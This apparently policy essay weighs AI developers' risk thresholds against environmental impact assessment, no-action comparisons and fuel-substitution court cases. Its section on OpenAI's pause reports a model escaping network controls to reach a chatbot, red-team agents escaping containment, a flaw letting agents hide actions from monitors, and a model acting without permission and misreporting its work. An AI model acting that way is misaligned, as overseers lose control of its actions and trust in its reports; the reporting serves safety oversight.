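The four leaders had different policies. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but in February 2026 a new version of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it had described. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material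 and unjustifiable". Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on what people would gain by taking it, so xAI's wording seems to require a comparison of risks and benefits that its stated limits do not provide.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company with careful staff would score badly if its document was vague, and a company that set its risk limits too high could still score well by promising sound procedures. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the Emirati company G42's third-placed framework.

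Vague wording in developers' frameworks still matters, because governments have begun to rely on these documents. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a company that only promised to consider pausing will be difficult to fine for failing to pause.

Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margin and use their thresholds in different ways. Some developers hold that a model that crosses a threshold should not go ahead. Others require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. A company that takes the second approach could go on releasing more dangerous models indefinitely, as long as it could keep adding safeguards.

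In OpenAI's recent releases, a Critical rating led to restrictions rather than a decision against release. In September 2026 the company announced that its Astra model had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped version of the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each stage. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

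### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled release

The defenders have better evidence from September 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that month and cancelled a planned release days later. The two decisions had different causes and involved different models.

The pause followed a containment failure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a research model training on 20 September was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models.

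OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported that the agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

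In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

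The cancelled release was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and telling users about its work. Jain also described "a trade-off" in safety, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but the same persistence could make it exceed the limits its users had set.

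Defenders see this as evidence that the system works. OpenAI tested a model, found that it fell short, and gave up a launch that was weeks away. The decision also undermines the claim that no large developer is in a position to withhold a model.

However, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had fixed in advance. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not name. "The bar" might have been a number in an internal document or a judgement managers reached after seeing the results. Only the first would be a risk acceptance criterion in the strict sense.

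The comparison with the predecessor is close to a no-action analysis, because customers who did not get GPT-6.1 Astra would keep using GPT-6 Astra. But Jain's public explanation was about the new model's behaviour and did not cover what customers would lose by waiting or how much harm the delay would prevent.

A worse result than a predecessor's does not always stop a release, either. Mint also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations. These results may not describe the safeguarded service that customers use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and a published comparison of each with its predecessor would help outsiders understand why.

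Both interruptions were short. The company intended to keep working on the underlying model after it cancelled the launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Since GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade. The delay is good evidence that a developer can postpone a release, but weak evidence that it would abandon a whole line of work. The episode also fits Measure 4.2, under which a developer that fails an assessment adds safeguards and tries again.

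OpenAI has since made its process more demanding. It now uses safety cases throughout training and accepts that they slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's policy statement of 18 November. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These evaluators could make it harder for a developer to pass a bad model, but evaluating safeguards will not show whether the public would be better off without a model that deserves to pass.

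### A model that passes and still does more harm than good

Suppose the developer of the model that finds software flaws sets its limit at 80 serious break-ins a year and expects 70 with the model and its safeguards in place. The model passes whether there would be 50 break-ins without it or 90, because the limit doesn't depend on that number. With a limit of 60, the model would fail in both cases, even though it would make people safer in the second.

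Actual tiers measure capabilities instead of break-ins, but they have the same problem. Whether a model that can find unknown flaws makes hospitals less safe depends on what attackers and defenders can already do.

Defenders can respond by setting a limit on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it. For example, the developer might accept up to 25 additional break-ins a year. This is a better test, and the Code's wording about barriers to entry already suggests it. But the developer would need to forecast the future without the model, which is the hardest part of a no-action analysis. And a model that added 20 break-ins would still pass, even if its only other use was writing advertisements that older models could write equally well.

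A more convincing reply is that a sufficiently low limit makes the comparison with no action unnecessary. If a model would cause one minor incident in ten years, almost any benefit would justify it, and a long report on the future without it would not be worth writing. This is probably true of most AI models, and people accept ordinary products without asking whether the world needs them for the same reason.

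The reply works only if outsiders know that the limit is low. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies defined its tolerance by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not state what chance of such harm it would accept. If a disaster would kill 5,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means 50 deaths a year on average, while a chance of 1 in 100,000 means one death every 20 years. A reader of the framework could not tell which of these risks OpenAI would tolerate, even though the first would need a very strong justification and the second might need hardly any.

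Several acceptable risks can also add up to an unacceptable one. The Code requires developers to judge the overall risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave out the method for doing this or only imply it. The danger of a cyberattack is hard to add to a loss of privacy or of trust in the news. Risk managers in other fields sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer could use this principle to argue that a model's help in repairing software outweighs its help to criminals, but the developer would have to estimate both against a future without the model.

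The developer must also have identified the risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none of the others scored above 10%. A no-action analysis would not reveal unknown dangers either. But unlike a check of known risks against a limit, it would give the developer a reason to be cautious about a model with small benefits, because even a modest chance of unforeseen harm could outweigh those benefits.

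Defenders of thresholds also object, with good reason, that a developer allowed to weigh benefits will be tempted to use them to excuse a model that exceeded the threshold. A company that had promised never to release a model above a certain level of danger could announce that the medical benefits were too great to delay. The limit would then be one consideration among many, and companies with more optimistic forecasts of benefits would be less constrained by it.

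Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the threshold test to come first. A model that failed would stay unreleased whatever its expected benefits, and the developer would write the no-action comparison only for a model that had passed. The comparison could then count against a release but could not overturn a failed test. Some useful models would stay unreleased as a result, such as the one that failed the limit of 60 but would have prevented 20 break-ins.

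Restricted access might recover part of that loss. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, considered serious. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, and OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The benefit appears large, but to compare it with the no-action alternative, OpenAI would have to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own, how many the maintainers would have found with existing tools, and whether the maintainers could install the repairs before someone else learned to exploit the flaws.

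## The case against the environmental model, and the record it rests on

Some people think AI developers should not adopt environmental assessment at all, though they may accept that comparing a model with no model sounds sensible. They argue that American agencies have written such comparisons for more than fifty years, and that the documents take years to prepare and seldom stop a project. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns the environmental impact statement, the longest and rarest kind of NEPA review.

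### What the critics say

According to the law firm Holland & Hart's *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), critics regard NEPA as the place where complex infrastructure projects "go to die". Wedeking (2025), writing for the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, mostly blames the courts. Congress said little about what an impact statement must contain, so judges filled the gap, and they repeatedly faulted agencies for describing an effect without measuring it, using old data, or overlooking one more alternative. An agency that expects such rulings will write a longer statement.

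The House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) made similar complaints in a memo for a hearing that July, calling the process cumbersome and blaming it for higher costs in transport, forestry and energy. Wind and solar developers also complain, and they can't easily be dismissed as opponents of environmental protection. According to *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, by the clean-energy trade body ACORE, the impact statement is among the largest sources of delay for some large projects and has taken as long as nine years.

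Their experience supports a deeper criticism, that assessment treats inaction as the safe choice. While an agency studies a proposed wind farm, a gas plant may keep running in its place. Officials have more to fear from approving a bad project than from delaying a good one, because newspapers can photograph dead fish below a new mine more easily than the harm to people who breathe dirtier air when a wind farm opens late.

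Critics also say that the comparison often comes too late to matter. *Can We Get “Alternatives Analysis Redux” Please*, Longueville's paper for a conference of impact assessors, reports the view that the study of alternatives has become "post-hoc analysis of a decision already made", which the agency carries out to promote its project. This complaint comes from a supporter of the method, since Longueville wants the older practice back.

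Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, apply this criticism to AI. They argue that American officials assessed effects piecemeal, and that impact statements came to justify a project's effects when they should have held someone accountable for them. Their AI examples are more persuasive than their historical evidence, which is thin because it comes mainly from a 1976 article, written when agencies had been producing impact statements for only six years.

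Mehta and colleagues looked at a completed version of Canada's questionnaire for automated decision systems, for a tool that reads employee reviews. It opened with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and gave the official no room to explain the answers. They thought the questionnaire might work mainly as a rubber stamp. China instead asks companies for written answers about their algorithms. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read part of a filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found it so general that someone unfamiliar with the algorithm could have guessed the contents.

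A no-action chapter for a frontier model could easily have the same problem. A developer could write that withholding the model would deprive the public of important benefits and leave the field to less careful competitors, then paste the same two sentences into the chapter for its next model. Mehta and colleagues still want developers to do assessments, and to keep updating the documents after release as people's use of a system shows what it does.

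### How long the statements are, and how long they take

The House committee's memo puts the average impact statement at more than 600 pages, citing a 2020 report by the Council on Environmental Quality. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) gives lower figures for energy projects. Zapatka and Landau worked with the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes cleaner energy, and used a government collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents. After Congress set page limits in June 2023, the median length of an energy statement fell from 260 pages to 212, and the mean fell from 317 to 269. These figures count every 500 words as a page and leave out appendices, so the printed documents are often much longer.

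The limits have had only a modest effect so far. Of the energy statements that agencies finished after the change, 32% met the ordinary limit of 150 pages, another 33% met the 300-page limit for extraordinarily complex projects, and the other 35% exceeded 300 pages. Some of these were already well under way when Congress acted, and Zapatka and Landau warn that the drop in length may have other causes. Decades before the limits, participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Effectiveness Study* were already worried about how long the process took and how detailed the analysis was.

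Figures for how long agencies take depend on the period measured. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) measured from an agency's public notice that it would write an environmental impact statement to its final decision on the project. The main figures in the Council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) stop earlier, at the final statement. The *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, edited by Nicholson (2025) for the National Association of Environmental Professionals, contains a separate count.

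| Year agencies finished the statement | End of the period | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Decision | 3.5 years | 4.5 years | Council on Environmental Quality, 2020 |
| 2021–2024 | Decision | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | Council on Environmental Quality, 2025 |
| 2024 | Final statement | 2.2 years | Not given | Council on Environmental Quality, 2025 |
| 2024 | Final statement | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | Nicholson |

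The two medians for 2024 differ partly because the Council left out supplements to earlier statements, while Nicholson's contributors included most of them. The sources also give different shares of statements that met the two-year deadline Congress set in 2023. The Council's figure is 41%. Nicholson's report gives 33% in one place and 52.5% in another, but 33% must be the right one, because the report's year-by-year breakdown shows that 52.5% is the share agencies finished within three years.

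A few very slow statements pull the mean far above the median. Of the 2024 statements in Nicholson's report, the quickest took 203 days and the slowest took 17 years, and the Forest Service wrote both. The Council reasonably prefers the median because it describes a typical case. But a company deciding whether to invest in a transmission line also has reason to worry about the slow cases, because it can't know in advance that its own will be typical.

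All these figures cover only finished statements, so they exclude any that an agency began in 2015 and is still writing. The mix of projects also changes. Agencies issued 306 final statements in 2004, 78 in 2023 and 123 in 2024. The Council expected the recent reforms to take several more years to show their full effect.

Even the improved median time would be far too long for a frontier model. OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. If it had needed to complete a typical impact statement before launching that model, it would have finished in late 2028, by which time the model would be obsolete.

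### Whether the assessment causes the delay

Defenders of NEPA reply that a project can be slow for many reasons. An author for the Center for Progressive Reform, a pro-regulation think tank, found that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project or policy. Zapatka and Landau point to other causes, including financing, supply chains and shortages of agency staff, but they did not test whether NEPA delayed the projects in their data.

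The official figures can't settle the argument over delay, because the Council on Environmental Quality did not try to identify its causes. The Council also counted months when nobody was working on the impact statement, such as when an applicant was redesigning its project or Congress had not provided the money. The figures for the period after the final statement give the defenders some support. The rules generally made agencies wait 30 days before deciding, but the median was 2.8 months, and the Council attributed the extra time to something other than its own rules.

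The critics' remaining claim is weaker than the one they usually make, but still substantial. An environmental impact statement takes years, and sometimes a project could have gone ahead in that time, but these figures don't show how often. The delay problem is probably worse for a frontier model than for a highway. A highway's builders have to buy land and arrange finance during the review anyway, whereas a developer with finished weights can release them within days, so almost any time it spent only on the assessment would be delay.

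The other reply is that most reviews do not require a full statement. Of roughly 32,000 energy reviews in Zapatka and Landau's data, 91% were categorical exclusions, which agencies use for kinds of action that their experience shows are normally harmless and complete in days or weeks. Many of these exclusions concern research grants and office business, so the percentage exaggerates how easily a power plant gets approval. Larger solar plants were more likely to need a fuller review.

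Ruple, Pleune and Heiny noted that earlier research had dealt almost entirely with full environmental impact statements, and that little was known about how long the other 99% of NEPA decisions took. The Council cites an average of 9.6 months for the shorter environmental assessments at the Department of Transportation, but that average covers only assessments the department both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it excludes the slowest ones.

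### Lawsuits

Opponents of a project can sue over a poor statement, and critics say this risk makes every statement longer. The Congressional Research Service reports that people have challenged fewer than 1% of the federal actions NEPA covers. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 13 years of official data on 1,499 federal court opinions. They found one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions, and the rate fell during the period.

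These rates are accurate, but they do not refute the critics' argument. Nearly all NEPA decisions are routine, and hardly anyone sues over a research grant. The risk of a lawsuit is much higher for a pipeline or a large solar farm. The threat also affects agencies that nobody sues, because they write their impact statements expecting that a judge may review them.

The House committee reports that a lawsuit over an impact statement takes 4.2 years on average to resolve. It also counts about 39 NEPA appeals a year between 2013 and 2022, 56% more than the yearly rate for 2001 to 2015, although the two periods overlap by three years. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counts fewer, but the 32 appeals court decisions it found in 2025 were also above its average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024.

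Agencies usually win in court. They won 19 of the 26 substantive appeals court rulings from 2024 listed in Nicholson's report, or 73% (the report prints 81%). But when an agency loses, the court ordinarily cancels the approval, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a single defeat can undo years of work. Holland & Hart expects shorter reviews, partly because of *Seven County*.

An AI law could avoid all of this litigation by letting a regulator challenge a developer's comparison and giving nobody else the right to sue. But a regulator with few staff might keep accepting, year after year, comparisons that cover the no-action alternative in two vague paragraphs.

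### Whether the comparison changes decisions

Even quick impact statements would be a waste if they changed nothing. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, concluded that assessments had influenced projects far less than their original supporters had hoped. Cashmore (2004) summarised the research similarly, writing that assessment seemed to offer more in theory than it had delivered in practice.

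More recent studies have measured what changes during a review. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statement processes spanning 22 years and recorded what agencies changed and whether they credited the public. Comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of the 108 and credited comments in 69 of those. They changed the plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited comments every time.

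This perfect score calls for some caution, because an agency gains goodwill by thanking the public for a change it may have meant to make anyway. Stava and colleagues also give two different figures for how often agencies made the largest kind of change, choosing a new preferred alternative. The figure is 11% in one sentence and 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, in another. Either way, most agencies ended up with roughly the project they started with, in modified form.

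In *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (2016), Ruple and Capone compared the damage predicted at different stages of review in impact statements for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. Predicted damage fell mainly between the draft and the final statement, and only slightly between the final statement and the decision. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, explained some of the reduction but not all of it. Predicted damage fell further when agencies had considered a broader range of alternatives. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to compare several kinds of release, though an agency may simply study more alternatives when a project is easy to change.

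Ruple and Capone (2017), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, reviewed 16 impact statements for revised Bureau of Land Management land-use plans in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming, completed between 2004 and 2014. The new plans applied stricter drilling conditions to more land. Ruple and Capone found no statistically significant change in the number of jobs or the pace of oil and gas development. Sixteen plans are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result counts against the claim that protections identified through a review always cause large economic losses.

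These figures measure how projects change, not how often agencies choose no action. A "new preferred alternative" might mean leaving a forest alone or moving a road a short distance. The official timing data can't supply a rate either, because the Council removes statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled. Without a reliable overall rate, there is little support for the claim that agencies almost never choose no action, or for its opposite. Critics also have good examples of no-action chapters that are a formality, but these don't show how common the practice is.

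The Council's 2025 data give limited evidence about projects that stopped late. Of 1,903 final statements, 1,768 had a signed decision by 30 November 2024 and 135 did not. Many of the 135 were probably recent and still awaiting a decision, but in other cases the agency may have finished the analysis and then dropped the project. The 2020 report left out statements without a signed decision.

Chile's records are more informative about withdrawal. *The Environmental Impact Assessment of Sanitation Projects in Chile* covers all 5,336 sanitation projects that entered the national assessment system between 1994 and 2019. The authorities approved 62% and rejected 4.2%, while applicants withdrew 15.4%, or nearly four projects for each one rejected. Most of the rest never got past the system's initial check. Among fish farms and similar projects, 9.4% were rejected and 8.8% withdrawn.

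Assessment did not cause all those withdrawals. Some applicants ran out of money, and others may have come back with a better design. About 95% of the sanitation projects needed only a short declaration instead of a full study. Still, counting only refusals would miss most of the projects that stopped during review.

Some projects never enter the records. A company that knows it will have to explain why its dam is better than no dam may drop the idea before it files anything. Defenders of assessment make this argument, and it is probably true to some extent. Critics can reply that a company may also drop a good project because it expects four years of paperwork, and that nobody records that loss either. Unless someone finds a way to count both kinds of abandoned projects, the argument favors neither side.

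### What people lose while a developer waits

A proper account of the no-action alternative has to describe the harm of not acting, so the charge that assessment treats inaction as safe is a poor criticism of that alternative, though a good criticism of delay. Congress moved in this direction in 2023, when it added the negative impacts of not acting to NEPA. For a frontier model, the most important of these impacts may be medical and scientific work that is delayed or never happens.

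A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should count the delay in its benefits, not the whole benefit. If a treatment would arrive in six years with the model and six and a half without it, withholding the model means patients go without the treatment for six more months. The developer also has to consider whether delays elsewhere would cancel the gain. Saving six months in the laboratory helps patients little if the drug then waits an extra six months for a hospital to test it.

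This example, with invented figures, shows how such a gain would enter the comparison. Suppose a treatment for a heart disease would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that releasing its model to the public now would bring the treatment forward by six months. Withholding the model for good would then result in 200 more deaths on average (2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2). Waiting three months to improve the safeguards would lose half of the benefit, while giving the model only to medical laboratories would keep 90% of it. People would also misuse the model, for instance to attack hospital computers, and the number of deaths this caused would depend on who had access.

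| Option (invented figures) | Deaths from later treatment | Deaths from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release now | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Public release in three months, with better safeguards | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Medical laboratories only | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| No release | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A developer that counted only misuse would conclude that no release was the best of the four options, when it is the worst once the delayed treatment is counted. The critics are right about this much, and any assessment of a frontier model that left out forgone benefits would deserve harsh criticism.

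The example does not favour releasing everything at once either. A developer that compared only immediate public release with no release would choose public release and miss the option that results in the fewest deaths. Most of the medical benefit comes from a small number of laboratories, while most of the misuse comes from the general public. When benefits and dangers come from different users, a developer can often keep much of the benefit without accepting all the danger.

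The 20% is the weakest number in the example, and the developer has a financial interest in making it large. If the true chance were 5%, withholding the model would lead to 50 deaths, fewer than public release now (150) or in three months (65), but more than laboratory access (15). The developer should therefore publish a range for the benefit and state the value at which the ranking changes. Readers who think the developer is too optimistic could then check whether a lower figure matters.

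Some benefits cannot be converted into lives saved. A model might prove a theorem years before mathematicians would have, and nobody knows whether the theorem will ever be useful. The developer could report how much earlier the result would come and who is waiting for it, without assigning the proof a value in lives. A small chance of a disaster that kills millions should be listed separately, not folded into average deaths, because people may reasonably refuse to accept that risk in exchange for getting a treatment sooner.

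Delay caused by the assessment also does harm. In the example, a three-month delay leads to 100 deaths even if the developer learns nothing from it. To justify the assessment, the developer would have to do it alongside testing it would do anyway, or have a good reason to think the extra months would lead to a better decision.

### A comparison short enough to be useful

An impact statement is long partly because it covers so many subjects. The agency may have to describe fish, noise, traffic and the view from a nearby town, often with advice from several other agencies. A no-action comparison for an AI model would require only one part of that work. The developer will already have gathered much of the evidence during its safety tests, so the comparison might take 20 pages.

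Lawmakers could also borrow the categorical exclusion. A small update that makes a model slightly better at translation would need only a paragraph, while a model with substantially greater capabilities would need the full comparison. Zapatka and Landau warn that an agency damages the process when it uses exclusions mainly to save time on actions that do not clearly qualify. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to do the same, so someone else should decide which models qualify.

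A page limit alone will not keep the document short, since a third of recent energy statements have exceeded theirs. A deadline would probably do more, as long as missing it did not just extend the wait. For example, if the developer submitted its comparison and the regulator did not respond in time, the developer could be free to decide. That rule would suit most models, but a developer should not proceed with one that might help someone make a biological weapon just because an overworked regulator missed the deadline.

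However, brevity makes the other criticism worse. Canada's questionnaire was quick to complete because it required so little information. A short comparison will be worth reading only if the developer has to commit to estimates that someone can check later, rather than claim "significant benefits to society."

Mehta and colleagues' proposal for continual updating would help here. Six months after a release, the developer could check its forecast against what had happened. If it had expected 70 serious break-ins in a year and investigators had already traced 200 to its model, it would have to redo the comparison.

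## If one developer abstains, will another proceed?

A developer that describes the future without its model has to forecast what its rivals would do, and that forecast can determine the result of the comparison. If a competitor would soon offer something equally dangerous, holding the model back might protect nobody while depriving the public of its benefits. Someone who favours the strict habitats rule could call this argument an excuse, since every company can make it about the others. A supporter of risk thresholds could ignore rivals and assess only the model.

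Governments have faced the same question about coal and oil. Officials have often argued that if one company leaves fuel in the ground, another will extract the same amount elsewhere that it would not have extracted otherwise. This is called substitution. In three cases from the United States and Britain, judges examined the claim closely and found that officials had not shown it to be true.

### Coal from another mine

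The Bureau of Land Management controls much of Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the largest source of American coal. It approved four leases that would keep two surface mines open, one for about four more years and the other for about nine. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, almost a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that coal in power stations would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008.

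The Bureau of Land Management's impact statement compared the coal leases with a no-action alternative and found no appreciable difference in national emissions, reasoning that other mines would supply the same amount of coal. Writing for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Briscoe (2017) called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and held that it was arbitrary (*WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*).

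One problem was that the bureau had not examined how much coal other mines had, how fast they could extract it or how much more it would cost. It relied on a government forecast of growing coal use but ignored the forecast's price predictions. In the forecast's high-cost case, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main case, and Americans burned 16% less of it. The bureau itself had written that the replacement coal would be more expensive.

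The court also found the assumption irrational, because closing two low-cost mines would normally raise the price of coal, and some power companies would then switch to other fuels. The bureau replied that a growing population would need more electricity, but it had not worked out whether this added demand would offset the effect of the higher price.

The forecast partly supports the bureau's position, because a price increase of more than half reduced power stations' coal use by only about a sixth. But imperfect substitution can still matter a great deal when the project is large. If other mines replaced 90% of the coal, not burning the other 10% would avoid about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, minus the emissions from any fuels used instead.

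Briscoe did not require the bureau to use a computer model, and she noted that the environmental groups had offered no factual support for their own view when they commented on the draft. The court told the bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in force. Mining had already begun under three of them.

### Oil by another route

In Alaska, officials went further and claimed that refusing a project would lead to higher emissions than approving it. Hilcorp wanted to build a gravel island in the Beaufort Sea and extract about 120 million barrels of oil over 15 to 20 years. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management estimated that drilling would lead to greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64.57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the no-action alternative would lead to 89.94 million. The bureau reasoned that the oil replacing Hilcorp's would come from countries with weaker environmental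 standards and travel further.

Judge Paez (2020), in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, accepted the bureau's basic method, which compared the project's emissions with those from the fuels people would burn without it. But the bureau's model assumed that people in other countries would burn the same amount of oil with or without the project, when extra oil lowers the world price and leads them to burn more.

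The bureau said that the effect would be negligible and that it lacked reliable information about other countries. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected this reasoning because the model already relied on equally rough assumptions and because published studies had made such estimates. It held that the bureau had to estimate the effect or explain thoroughly why it could not. The court cancelled the approval, partly because of separate mistakes about the project's effects on polar bears.

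By the court's figures, the claimed advantage of drilling was 25.37 million tonnes, or 39% of the emissions from the project's own oil. That advantage would disappear if the omitted effect, extra oil burned abroad because of the drilling, equalled about 39% of the field's output.

Substitution mattered even more to the figures for Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry crude from Canada's oil sands to Nebraska and on to Gulf Coast refineries. The Congressional Research Service's *Keystone XL* (2017) explains the estimates in the State Department's 2014 impact statement. Producing, refining and burning the pipeline's oil would emit 147 to 168 million tonnes a year. The department subtracted the emissions from the crude that this oil would displace at American refineries, and put the increase at only 1.3 to 27.4 million tonnes.

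The subtraction assumed that each barrel of Canadian oil would displace a barrel from somewhere like Venezuela, Mexico or the Middle East. But producers there could sell the displaced barrel to someone else. Paez cited a 2014 study by Erickson and Lazarus, who found that including the world oil market made the pipeline's estimated effect on emissions four times as large.

In the no-action scenarios, the oil would travel by rail alone or by rail combined with tankers or other pipelines, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. The State Department concluded that approving or refusing any one transport project was unlikely to have much effect on how fast companies extracted the oil. Coleman reported on a Canadian law blog that the department estimated refusing the pipeline would raise emissions by 28 to 42 percent. The American Geosciences Institute's *State Department Releases Final Keystone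 XL Impact Statement* applies this range only to emissions from moving the oil. That is much more plausible, because a 28 percent increase in total emissions would be at least 41 million tonnes a year, while normal operation of the pipeline would emit only 1.44 million.

Two administrations relied on the same impact statement but reached opposite decisions. Secretary of State John Kerry refused the permit in 2015, partly because approval would "undermine U.S. climate leadership" and make it harder to persuade other countries to act. The next administration approved the pipeline in 2017 without a new analysis of emissions, reasoning that many countries had since announced climate plans, so approval would no longer weaken American influence. Neither administration quantified that influence, although it was an important part of the case for refusing.

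### A British mine that was supposed to replace American ones

In 2022 the British government approved a new coal mine at Whitehaven, in northwest England, which would produce about 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking by 2049. An expert witness for the objectors estimated that burning this coal would emit about 220 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company, West Cumbria Mining, argued that these emissions would not add to the global total, because steelmakers in Britain and Europe would buy its cheaper coal instead of American coal, and a roughly equal amount would stay in the ground in the United States.

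Mr Justice Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, cancelled the permission for the mine. The company's case depended on perfect or nearly perfect substitution. The minister had accepted only that "a significant degree" of substitution was likely, yet concluded that the mine's effect on global emissions would be broadly neutral. Holgate could not reconcile that conclusion with the minister's finding on substitution.

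The minister had also failed to consider where the American coal might go. Many American mines start and stop production as demand changes, so he assumed they would leave unneeded coal in the ground. But the objectors had evidence of growing demand in Asia. If Asian steelmakers bought the displaced coal, the new mine would increase total coal use.

Both sides in the case accepted that approval could influence other countries. The objectors thought a new coal mine would damage Britain's standing in climate negotiations, while the company thought a mine with net zero operating emissions would set a good example. Holgate rejected the minister's reasoning on this point too, because it relied on the faulty finding that the mine would not increase emissions.

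An AI developer that calls itself the most careful in the industry makes an argument similar to the coal company's when it claims that customers will use its model instead of a worse one. That may be true of those customers, but the worse model's developer can still sell it to others. The coal company's argument was stronger in one respect, because a steelmaker that has bought a tonne of coal from one mine does not need the same tonne from another, whereas a criminal can use two AI models as easily as one.

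### How much of the American case law remains

The two American rulings carry less authority than they did. Both relied on regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality has since removed, and in *Seven County* the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about which effects to study. *Bernhardt* is probably more vulnerable. The court gave the bureau little deference on economics, because the bureau's expertise was in managing oil and gas, and faulted it for leaving out the oil that people abroad would burn. A court today would be more likely to accept that omission.

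*WildEarth Guardians* is more likely to survive. The coal bureau had chosen to compare emissions and cited the result as a leading reason for its decision, so the court objected mainly that this reason had no support. Agencies may now be able to leave substitution out, but an agency that relies on it should still need evidence.

The 2023 amendment to NEPA could encourage more of these claims, because it mentions only the harms of not proceeding. An agency that followed the wording closely could count the harm from dirtier oil produced elsewhere but leave out the drop in oil consumption abroad, repeating the Alaskan mistake.

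### The same comparison for an AI model

Simple algebra shows what an AI developer would have to establish. Let *p* be the risk of a catastrophe from the developer's model, and *q* the risk from a rival's equivalent model if it appears. Let *a* be the chance that the rival's model appears if the developer goes ahead, and *b* the chance that it appears if the developer abstains.

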